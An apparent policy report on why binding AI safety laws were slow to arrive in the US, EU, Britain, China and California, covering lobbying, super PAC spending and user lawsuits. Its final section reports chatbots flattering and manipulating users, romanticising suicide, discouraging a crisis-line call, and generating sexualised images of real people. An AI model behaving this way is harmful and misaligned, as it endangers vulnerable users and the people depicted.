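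In November 2023, with negotiations almost over, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for general-purpose models instead, with no penalties at first. France and Germany did not want to burden their promising developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Negotiators reached a compromise in December that requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to businesses that build on them, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

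These duties began on schedule, but the EU postponed the rules the Act had started with, which cover high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. They were due in August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. The Commission argued that companies could not comply because the technical standards were not ready. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in May 2024 and also postponed it in 2025 before it took effect, while California's narrower law began on time. These are only four cases, but they suggest that narrower rules are easier to start on time. A law that covers a handful of developers needs much less preparation than one that covers every employer using software to sort job applications.

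### China and Britain

China had binding rules for generative AI less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. Its internet regulator published a draft in April 2023 and issued the final version with six other agencies in July. The rules took effect on 15 August. Companies offering generative AI to the public must avoid content that the state prohibits, such as calls to overthrow it. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The agencies could move quickly because they did not need a vote and had already written rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media.

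They also softened the draft, which would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final text requires them only to take effective measures to improve its accuracy. The rules do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. China therefore controlled chatbot output early, which mattered to the Communist Party, but its 2023 rules do much less about dangerous models that companies keep in-house.

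In 2023 the British government chose to rely on existing regulators and set up a well-funded institute to test frontier models, one of the first of its kind. In July 2024 a new Labour government promised to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Despite its large parliamentary majority, it had not published a bill by the end of 2025.

### Which explanations fit?

| Obstacle | US Congress | Britain | EU | California | China |
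|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little expertise | Yes | Much less | Yes | Partly | Unclear |
| Crowded calendar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little, since agencies wrote the rules |
| Dispute over preemption | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Fear of losing to rivals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opposition from someone able to block a law | Yes, especially from 2025 | Ministers held back their own bill | Three governments tried and got a compromise | Yes, in 2024 | No |

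Merve Hickok, who runs an AI policy organisation, told a House committee in March 2023 that the government lacked the expertise to manage AI's consequences (quoted in Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*). The problem persisted in June 2026, when Gizmodo reported that the federal office meant to evaluate frontier models had no funding for the job without approval from Congress. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would have given the office $300 million over three years.

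Yet Britain had more relevant expertise than almost any government and passed no AI law, while the EU passed its law before hiring its specialists. A shortage of experts seems to delay the work that follows a law's passage. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models was due in May 2025 and appeared in July, three weeks before the duties it covers began. According to The Framework (2026), an AI policy podcast, guidance on the AI Act's transparency rules came five days before enforcement was due to begin in August 2026.

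A crowded calendar gave US senators a plausible excuse for not passing an AI law in September 2026. The House was about to leave for six weeks, and some Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to delay the break until members had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican with his own bill to require a "kill switch", thought an AI law "would be impossible" before the election and unlikely in the weeks after it (Everett and Gold, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

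But by then Congress had already had almost four years to act. Belmore notes that two of Warner's other bills, on health-care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, did pass the Senate. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before August to concentrate on child safety. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, although AI companies' warnings were being widely reported. A full calendar mostly reflects what legislators ranked higher. In *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), News From The States predicted that only one AI measure would have a chance before the election, a fairly weak one on electricity costs, the issue on which voters had been pressing hardest.

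The dispute over preemption, or whether federal law should override state AI laws, is peculiar to the United States, so it could explain why Congress was slower than the EU. Europe also worried about differing rules, but that worry helped advance the AI Act. The EU based the Act on its power to prevent differing national rules from dividing the single market, and member states gave up some of their freedom to set their own rules in return for a shared law.

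American states were first offered a much worse deal, a ten-year ban on their AI laws with almost nothing in return. Even senators who might have accepted a strong federal law had reason to refuse it. Since then, many Democrats have been willing to give up state laws only for a good federal standard, while Cruz insists that any such standard override them. Each side can block the other's bill and can reasonably prefer no law to a bad deal, but waiting is easier for Republicans who want few rules anyway. The dispute has narrowed from all state AI laws to a few duties in three states, and a compromise looks easier than it did in 2025. The dispute over preemption can't explain why Congress did nothing in 2023, when no state had a frontier AI law to override.

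Johnson argued in September 2026 that with a moratorium on AI development "we will lose our edge to China". Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, quotes a post in which Trump wrote that China's president, Xi Jinping, had just announced that he would do nothing to stand in AI's way. By then, however, Chinese companies had been registering their chatbots with the state for three years.

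Johnson's argument is stronger against an actual moratorium. If American developers stopped and Chinese developers did not, the American lead would shrink, and US law would not bind the Chinese developers. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), but none of the four main proposals includes one. They would require tests, audits and reports, and would allow particular models to be stopped. In PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), Warner argued that the United States could strengthen safety without losing the race.

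It is unclear how much such rules would reduce America's lead. The Centre for the Governance of AI found that European law delayed some product launches, but a late launch in Europe does not delay a model's training. A 45-day wait before release would reduce a developer's sales but would not necessarily slow its research, unless the developer also had to stop using the model internally.

Every government in the table feared losing to competitors elsewhere. California could lose developers to other states, and France and Germany worried about American companies as much as Chinese ones. Because they all shared this fear, it can't explain why some acted and others did not. It better fits the content of the laws, since most of them became weaker before they passed.

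President Trump called the danger from AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Johnson thought the companies could "self-police". The Speaker largely controls what the House votes on and the president can veto what it passes, so their opposition was enough to stop a law in 2025 and 2026, even though some Republicans supported one.

President Biden wanted AI legislation, and Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic Senate majority leader, had made it a priority. Hickok and Rotenberg blame the failure to pass it on Schumer's decision to do much of the work in private meetings in 2023. Those meetings led to a policy roadmap in May 2024 that left the lawmaking to committees. Open hearings might have built more support, but a bill would still have needed 60 votes in the Senate and a majority in the Republican-controlled House.

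American lawmaking gives opponents an unusual number of chances to stop a bill. In California, one governor's veto delayed regulation by 15 months, from September 2024, when the first bill failed, to January 2026, when a second took effect. A federal bill can fail in committee, in either chamber, at the Senate's 60-vote threshold or by presidential veto, hurdles that China's agencies did not face.

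Britain's delay is harder to explain, because its government could have passed a law at almost any time. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers were delaying their bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. The report relied on unnamed Labour sources, but Britain had also joined the United States that month in declining to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. If the report is right, Trump's opposition slowed rules in a country where he had no veto. In the United States, the best explanation for the delay since 2025 is that leaders opposed binding rules and the political system gave them several ways to block them. For 2023 and 2024, low public pressure and a divided Congress are a better explanation.

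### Doesn't existing law already apply?

Trump answered calls for new rules by pointing to existing law. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", he wrote in September 2026. Existing law does cover some uses of AI. In April 2023, four federal agencies issued a joint statement that laws on discrimination, consumer protection and competition applied to automated systems. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in a primary. Eighteen days later, much sooner than a legislature would normally pass a new statute, the Federal Communications Commission announced that a 1991 law on automated calls covered AI-generated voices. It later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million.

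General laws also avoid the mistake the EU made in 2021, when it tied rules to the kinds of AI it could see at the time. Fraud, for example, is illegal whatever software the fraudster uses. Both the White House framework and the FRONTIER Act would leave such laws in place.

But these laws, like privacy law, make no one responsible for checking a model for dangerous capabilities before its release. The White House seems to have recognised this gap when it created a voluntary review for that purpose.

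The Defense Production Act is the best example for Trump's side. It was 73 years old when Biden used it to make frontier developers report on their models, so the president did have some power to demand information without a new law. Trump dropped that requirement in January 2025. He could use the Act again, but developers can't be sure what the next president will do with it. Oversight based on existing powers therefore depends on who holds them, and it offers companies less certainty than the single national standard many of them want.

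### The Congress that convenes in January 2027

Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Johnson will lose the power to keep bills off the House floor. Senate Democrats were already arguing in November over how to set up guardrails quickly, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who proposed the committee, wrote to both candidates for majority leader, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, asking for a "day-one plan" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He wanted outside evaluation of models, protection against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and consideration of a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control.

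Van Hollen replied within days. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that he promised a joint committee of the two chambers, along with bills to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and to make developers liable for the risks they create. A new committee could give members the expertise that Hickok found missing in 2023. It could also add another stage at which bills stall, since the Commerce Committee would be unlikely to give up its authority. The new Congress can start from the SAFE AI Act, published in December, or the FRONTIER Act, which has a Republican sponsor.

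Trump will still be president and can veto any bill the new Congress passes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees this as a chance for light regulation. Hickenlooper expected the Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would need four Republicans to bring most bills to a vote and 11 to override a veto, as well as two-thirds of the House. Hawley supports mandatory testing, but it would be hard to find ten more Republican senators who do. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election, though a federal standard is possible.

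Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Trump would find hard to veto, as Republicans tried with preemption in 2025. The annual defence bill is the usual choice. Trump vetoed that bill once, in December 2020, and Congress overrode him nine days later.

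## How far has industry influence delayed regulation?

Industry influence has weakened AI rules more clearly than it has delayed them. Companies influence bills in four main ways. They pay lobbyists to argue for or against measures in meetings with legislators and officials. They draft proposals, which saves legislators the work of writing their own. They also supply expertise. For example, an aide who wants to know how long a safety test takes may have to ask a company that would be required to run it. Finally, their executives and investors spend money on elections.

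Most estimates of industry influence rely on lobbying and election spending, because US law requires regular disclosure of both. The expertise companies offer Congress, which has little of its own, could matter more than this spending, but no public record shows how often aides have adopted a company's view of what is feasible.

### Lobbying

The newer AI companies are quickly increasing their federal lobbying, though older technology companies still spend more. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian report citing the *Financial Times*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much the same as in earlier years.

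*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, and had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in first-quarter spending by 11 technology and AI companies and their trade associations.

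The lobbying figures are not fully consistent. POGO's growth rate implies that its three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. But Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million and that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. Both sources can be right only if OpenAI spent almost nothing, so they probably count payments to outside lobbyists differently.

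A company reports one total for everything it lobbies on, from chip exports to government contracts, and some of these companies favour more oversight, so the totals don't show how much money went towards stopping safety rules. But OpenAI reported only about $260,000 of federal lobbying for all of 2023, which makes its spending a poor explanation for why Congress passed no such rules that year. Google, Microsoft and Meta already had large lobbying operations, so their influence remains a possible explanation.

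### How California's first bill changed

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, is a well-documented case of a bill changing after a company objected. That July, Anthropic told legislators it would support the bill only if they amended it. The bill as then written would have let the state's attorney general sue a developer over poor precautions before any disaster had happened, and created a new agency to oversee frontier models.

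In August, Scott Wiener, the bill's author, removed the agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. He also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe with one to take "reasonable care". He said the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes Anthropic's subsequent support for the bill as tentative.

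The amendments weakened the bill without slowing it, and the legislature passed it two weeks later. Newsom's veto then caused a delay. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, but so had Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress, and Newsom gave his own reasons for the veto. The companies' objections may have contributed to his decision, but it is impossible to tell how much.

### Two networks with opposite aims

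A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in 2026, each with one arm for Democratic races and another for Republican ones.

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the group had raised more than $100 million by June 2026.

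The network borrowed its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two share a leader, Josh Vlasto (Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*). Fairshake built up a huge fund and used it to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules and reward allies in both parties.

Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a connected nonprofit, Public First Action. The company said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). It also stipulated that the money couldn't be spent on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026), though Amodei himself gave the super PACs $1 million.

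That restriction may matter less than it appears, because a gift for policy work can free other donations for campaigns. Public First Action had more than $50 million in April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Anthropic was its only disclosed donor, and the law does not require the group to name the others. At least $30 million therefore came from sources the public can't identify, although the group campaigns for transparency.

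### How much they spent

Published totals for AI election spending range from about $50 million to $500 million because they cover different groups, races and dates. Public Citizen's $500 million includes cryptocurrency and sports-betting companies. The Nation (2026) also combines AI with cryptocurrency, and counts what the super PACs raised rather than what they spent. Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, covers AI groups up to August. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, separates the two industries and counts only spending on races for Congress, which leaves out state races. Meta gave $65 million to four super PACs for state races, according to The Daily Signal's *The New Kingmakers*.

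| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $500 million | Cryptocurrency, AI and sports-betting super PACs |
| $321 million | Money raised by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs by May 2026 |
| $250 million | Spending by both industries on races for Congress, to 3 November |
| $107 million | Money raised by AI super PACs by August |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on races for Congress, to 3 November |
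| $65 million | Meta's donations for state races |
| $55.5 million | Spending by AI super PACs on races for Congress, to August |
| $50.7 million | Spending by the two main AI networks on primaries for Congress |

White's $79 million is the most useful figure for the congressional elections, but it combines money from opposing sides. By late June, groups that favoured safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and groups that wanted more freedom to innovate had spent $22 million, according to figures Rogelberg takes from the newsletter Transformer. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group campaigning for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but that was wrong for super PAC spending on Congress.

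Leading the Future may have spent more than these totals show. It sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

### New York and South Carolina

The two networks' biggest fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, on 23 June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state assembly member and co-author of New York's RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, by Stan's count. Rogelberg's figure of $19 million for Bores also includes other groups that favour safety rules. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending a little lower, at $21.3 million. On all these counts, more AI money was spent supporting Bores than opposing him, but he lost to Micah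 Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but the winner, Lasher, promised to pursue the same AI rules and told the companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Lasher had been the favourite and was helped by a $10 million contribution from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, so the AI money may not have changed the result. Bot Mutiny quotes Bores as saying the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

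Of the competitive races in November, the industry spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate, according to Stan. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the figure at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Graham's association with the industry may have hurt her, but Democrats also won Senate races in Texas, Iowa and Kansas that day, so she might have lost anyway.

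### What a win rate hides

White listed 12 competitive races that drew cryptocurrency or AI money and had a result by the morning after the election. Nine involved AI groups, which gives a rough score for each group. Alliance for a Better Future, the third group in the table, is conservative and ran an advertisement promoting AI and warning against left-wing politicians who would regulate it.

| Group | Competitive races | Preferred candidate won |
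|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | South Carolina Senate, North Carolina 1st District | 0 of 2 |
| Public First | Nebraska Senate, Colorado 8th District, Alabama 2nd District | 2 of 3 |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas Senate | 0 of 4 |

These scores cover too few races to show which group is better at winning elections, and some of the money went on primaries. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although all seven losing candidates in the table were Republicans in a Democratic year and Public First had supported one of them.

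A group can easily raise its win rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. Fairshake said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million supported losing candidates. Leading the Future also put most of its roughly $10 million of general-election money into safe seats.

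Sledge calculates that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general elections, while White reports that 72% of cryptocurrency and AI money went to competitive races. Both figures can be right because White also counts primaries, such as the one in New York, and the $64 million cryptocurrency campaign in Ohio.

Industries can still buy goodwill by spending money on a safe seat. Sledge told The Intercept (2026) that they run advertisements about unrelated subjects and expect the winners to remember who paid. Fortune (2026) reported that in the Illinois primaries that March, AI and cryptocurrency groups mostly advertised promises to oppose Trump and support liberal policies, and only occasionally alluded to their industries. Because those advertisements were not about AI regulation, the results are weak evidence of what voters wanted on the issue.

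A super PAC can gain more from legislators' fear than from their goodwill. Suppose ten legislators plan to sponsor a safety bill and a super PAC spends $8 million against one of them. She wins, but the other nine drop their plans because they fear being targeted too. The super PAC has lost the only race it entered, yet it has deterred nine of the ten sponsors. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to send this kind of signal to other politicians.

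The New York primary distorts win rates in the opposite direction. White's tracker at Citation Needed typically counts a goal as achieved if a supported candidate wins or an opposed one loses. By that rule, Leading the Future succeeded in Manhattan, even though the winner had the same AI policy as the candidate the group had spent $8 million to defeat.

Deterrence is hard to prove because there is no record of the bills that legislators decided not to introduce. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, according to a count that POGO cites, so fear didn't stop them from proposing rules. They may still have been reluctant to vote for strong ones. The threat is probably weaker after November, and Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, which it can use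 to threaten candidates in 2028 without spending it.

### Two kinds of capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry's efforts repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that companies often want to be regulated, because rules such as licensing keep out competitors. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), describe a second form, corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or removed. They think anyone alleging capture should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it, and that the industry intended and helped cause the shift.

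AI companies have been accused of both kinds of regulatory capture. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It* accuses them of massive lobbying and of setting up "phony" coalitions, which would be corrosive capture. David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, made Stigler's kind of charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules that he said were damaging start-ups.

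California's Senate Bill 53, which Anthropic endorsed, is weak evidence for Sacks's claim. Its heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so they barely affect start-ups. The duties could still cost large rivals more than Anthropic if those rivals had done less safety work beforehand. The limits on development speed that Amodei requested in November would also help any leading company keep its position. Anthropic may therefore have a commercial motive, which is only one part of Carpenter and Moss's test.

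### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026)). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

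Under a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic reportedly pitched to Congress, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government would have to prove the risk to a court before blocking a model. The draft would also override some state laws (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

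The damage threshold and the 72-hour deadline closely resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but that bill requires licensed verifiers and allows emergency orders. Having to persuade a judge first could delay action by days or weeks when a model is already in use.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) thinks Anthropic put its business interests first. He argues that its draft bill could prevent stronger laws and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. The second point depends on whether the president's existing powers would be enough to stop such a release, which is uncertain. Anthropic replied that the draft contained policies it had been advocating to federal and state legislators since June. It later called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

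The draft is hard to reconcile with Sacks's accusation, because a company trying to burden its rivals with regulation would be unlikely to ask for less than Congress was already considering. Corrosive capture fits better, but only if the draft is compared with the FRONTIER Act, since even Anthropic's version would add oversight to existing federal law. Anthropic may also have thought that a modest bill could pass where a stronger one would fail, but the leaked text doesn't show whether it did.

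### OpenAI's change of position

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. The economist George Stigler argued that industries seek regulation that benefits them, and he would have expected this request from the market leader. Critics at the time suspected OpenAI of trying to protect its position, although Altman wanted to exempt smaller companies.

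OpenAI's later positions look more like corrosive capture. In August 2024 it opposed Senate Bill 1047, arguing that the federal government should deal with the risks the bill covered. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. By then Trump was president and Chinese developers had become stronger competitors, so OpenAI could have changed its mind for reasons other than profit. A licence would also have been worth less to OpenAI in 2025, because several rivals had caught up.

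These statements are better evidence of OpenAI's policy than Leading the Future's campaigns, since Brockman's donations are personal, but both take a similar position on state laws. The industry's super PACs consistently demand a single national framework, as Stan (2026) explains in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. Even Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state rules. The public seems unenthusiastic about blocking state rules. In a November 2025 YouGov poll cited by Public Citizen, 57% opposed using the annual defence bill to block state AI regulation and 19% supported it, though some people may have objected mainly to the use of a defence bill.

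Congress has so far refused the industry's main demand, which is to override state AI laws. That demand has still helped delay a federal law by prolonging the dispute over preemption, and companies that prefer few rules lose little while the dispute lasts.

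## What power have users had over safeguards?

Users have no lobbyists, but they have won some safeguards within weeks, usually after a chatbot appeared to harm someone and the family sued. They have had little influence over dangers they can't see. One of their most successful campaigns brought back a model known for flattering people.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when a product gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Leaving is simple, but the company learns only that something is wrong, while customers who complain can explain what to fix. Exit can also weaken voice. In Hirschman's example of a declining state school, the parents who care most about teaching move their children to private schools, and the school loses its best-informed critics. A developer could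 lose its most safety-minded customers in the same way and then hear less about safety from those who stay.

Lawsuits are a third route. One family can sue without persuading anyone else to join, and people who never used the product can sue too. But a claimant must normally have suffered an injury, and normally needs a lawyer.

| Complaint | Route | What the company did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
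| Character.AI and a 14-year-old's suicide | Lawsuit, October 2024 | Limited sexual conversations with minors | Same day |
| The same, with later cases | Lawsuits and pressure from officials | Ended open-ended chats for under-18s | 13 months |
| ChatGPT and a 16-year-old's suicide | Lawsuit, August 2025 | Introduced parental controls | 34 days |
| OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o | Voice, August 2025 | Promised to restore it for paying users | About a day |
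| Sexualised images made with Grok | Voice and government action, from December 2025 | Limited the tool to paying users, then restricted edits of real people | About two weeks, then five days |
| OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon | Exit and voice, February 2026 | Announced limits on surveillance | About three days |

### Teenagers' deaths and age limits

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company after her son, Sewell Setzer, died in February 2024 following months of intimate conversations with its chatbots. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company introduced its first changes on the day she sued. The company is unlikely to have designed them in a day, so the lawsuit probably affected their timing more than their content.

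Those changes left serious problems. In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, Dupré (2026) recalls that her publication found many suicide-themed chatbots on the platform shortly after the lawsuit. Some advertised expertise in prevention but romanticised suicide in conversation, and one discouraged the reporters from contacting a crisis line.

A year later, on 29 October 2025, Character.AI went further and announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November and check users' ages (Nolan, 2025). By then more families had sued, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had begun an inquiry into companion chatbots, and two senators had just introduced a bill to ban them for minors. The lawsuits were not the only reason for the change, but they had given officials specific cases to act on. The families' lawyers also worried that Character.AI's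 ban would suddenly cut off young people who had become emotionally dependent on the chatbots (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

OpenAI moved faster. Adam Raine's parents sued the company on 26 August 2025, four months after their son's death, claiming that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI denied responsibility, but on 29 September it let parents link their accounts to their teenagers'. *Introducing parental controls* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that linked accounts filter out more of the graphic and sexual content, and that parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. If software detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and alert the parents if they see signs of acute distress.

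OpenAI also credits advice from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both officials were then deciding whether to accept the company's plan to restructure as a more conventional business, which gave them leverage that no family had.

These controls depend on families setting them up. The teenager has to accept the link and can later undo it, although the parent gets a notice. More importantly, a parent has to suspect a problem. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) quotes Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, as saying the family "were not worried" about ChatGPT, which Mathias had first used for schoolwork. OpenAI had begun estimating users' ages that January so it could apply teenage settings without a parent's help. According to an update to OpenAI's *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua*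 (2025), the Indonesian version of its announcement, the company extended its alerts in July to cases such as when it bans a linked teenager for violent activity.

### What the courts have left open

Adults have sued too. The Associated Press reported seven new suits against OpenAI in November 2025, six of them on behalf of adults. By December 2026 a San Francisco judge was coordinating 33 cases, including Habib's. A central dispute, according to Focal News, is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, a family can win by showing that its design was defective, even if OpenAI took reasonable care. If it is a service, as OpenAI argues, the family would generally have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

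Garcia's case might have helped answer that question. A federal judge let her product claims proceed in May 2025, but Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle before trial. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) counts five settled cases. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability. Settling can be the right choice for a grieving family, but it gives other developers very little guidance on which safeguards the law requires.

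Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports from the company's filings that legal costs from the lawsuits against it contributed, but that the business would have been unsustainable without them. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that accounts belonging to under-18s would not transfer.

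The bankruptcy may not frighten other founders much. Character.AI's founders had returned to Google in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal, two months before Garcia sued the company, although her lawsuit also named them and Google.

### Grok's victims were not its customers

In late December 2025 people on Elon Musk's social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of women so that the women appeared almost naked. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

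On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image tool to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool, but made a harmful feature part of the paid subscription. Over the next few days Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain and California opened investigations. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters tested Grok after the change and still got sexualised images of people, even after telling it that those people did not consent.

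Cancelling subscriptions could do little here, because many of the women in the photographs had none to cancel and some subscribers wanted the images. Some victims sued, but a case takes months or years. Public complaints worked quickly because governments could threaten X with fines or a ban.

### The campaign for GPT-4o

Users can also demand a riskier product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because the update flattered people too much. On 7 August OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described losing a friend. About a day later, Sam Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

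These protesters fit Hirschman's expectation that loyal customers complain before leaving, and few customers are as loyal as people who think of a product as a companion. OpenAI could also satisfy them easily, because restoring an existing model was far quicker than building a new safeguard.

OpenAI had removed GPT-4o partly to simplify a confusing menu of models, so it would be too simple to say that users defeated a safety measure. The conflict with safety was clearer that September, when users also objected after OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations to a more cautious model even if they had chosen GPT-4o. Yet the lawsuits filed in November accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was too flattering and psychologically manipulative. Some families blamed a user's death on the same warmth that other users were campaigning for.

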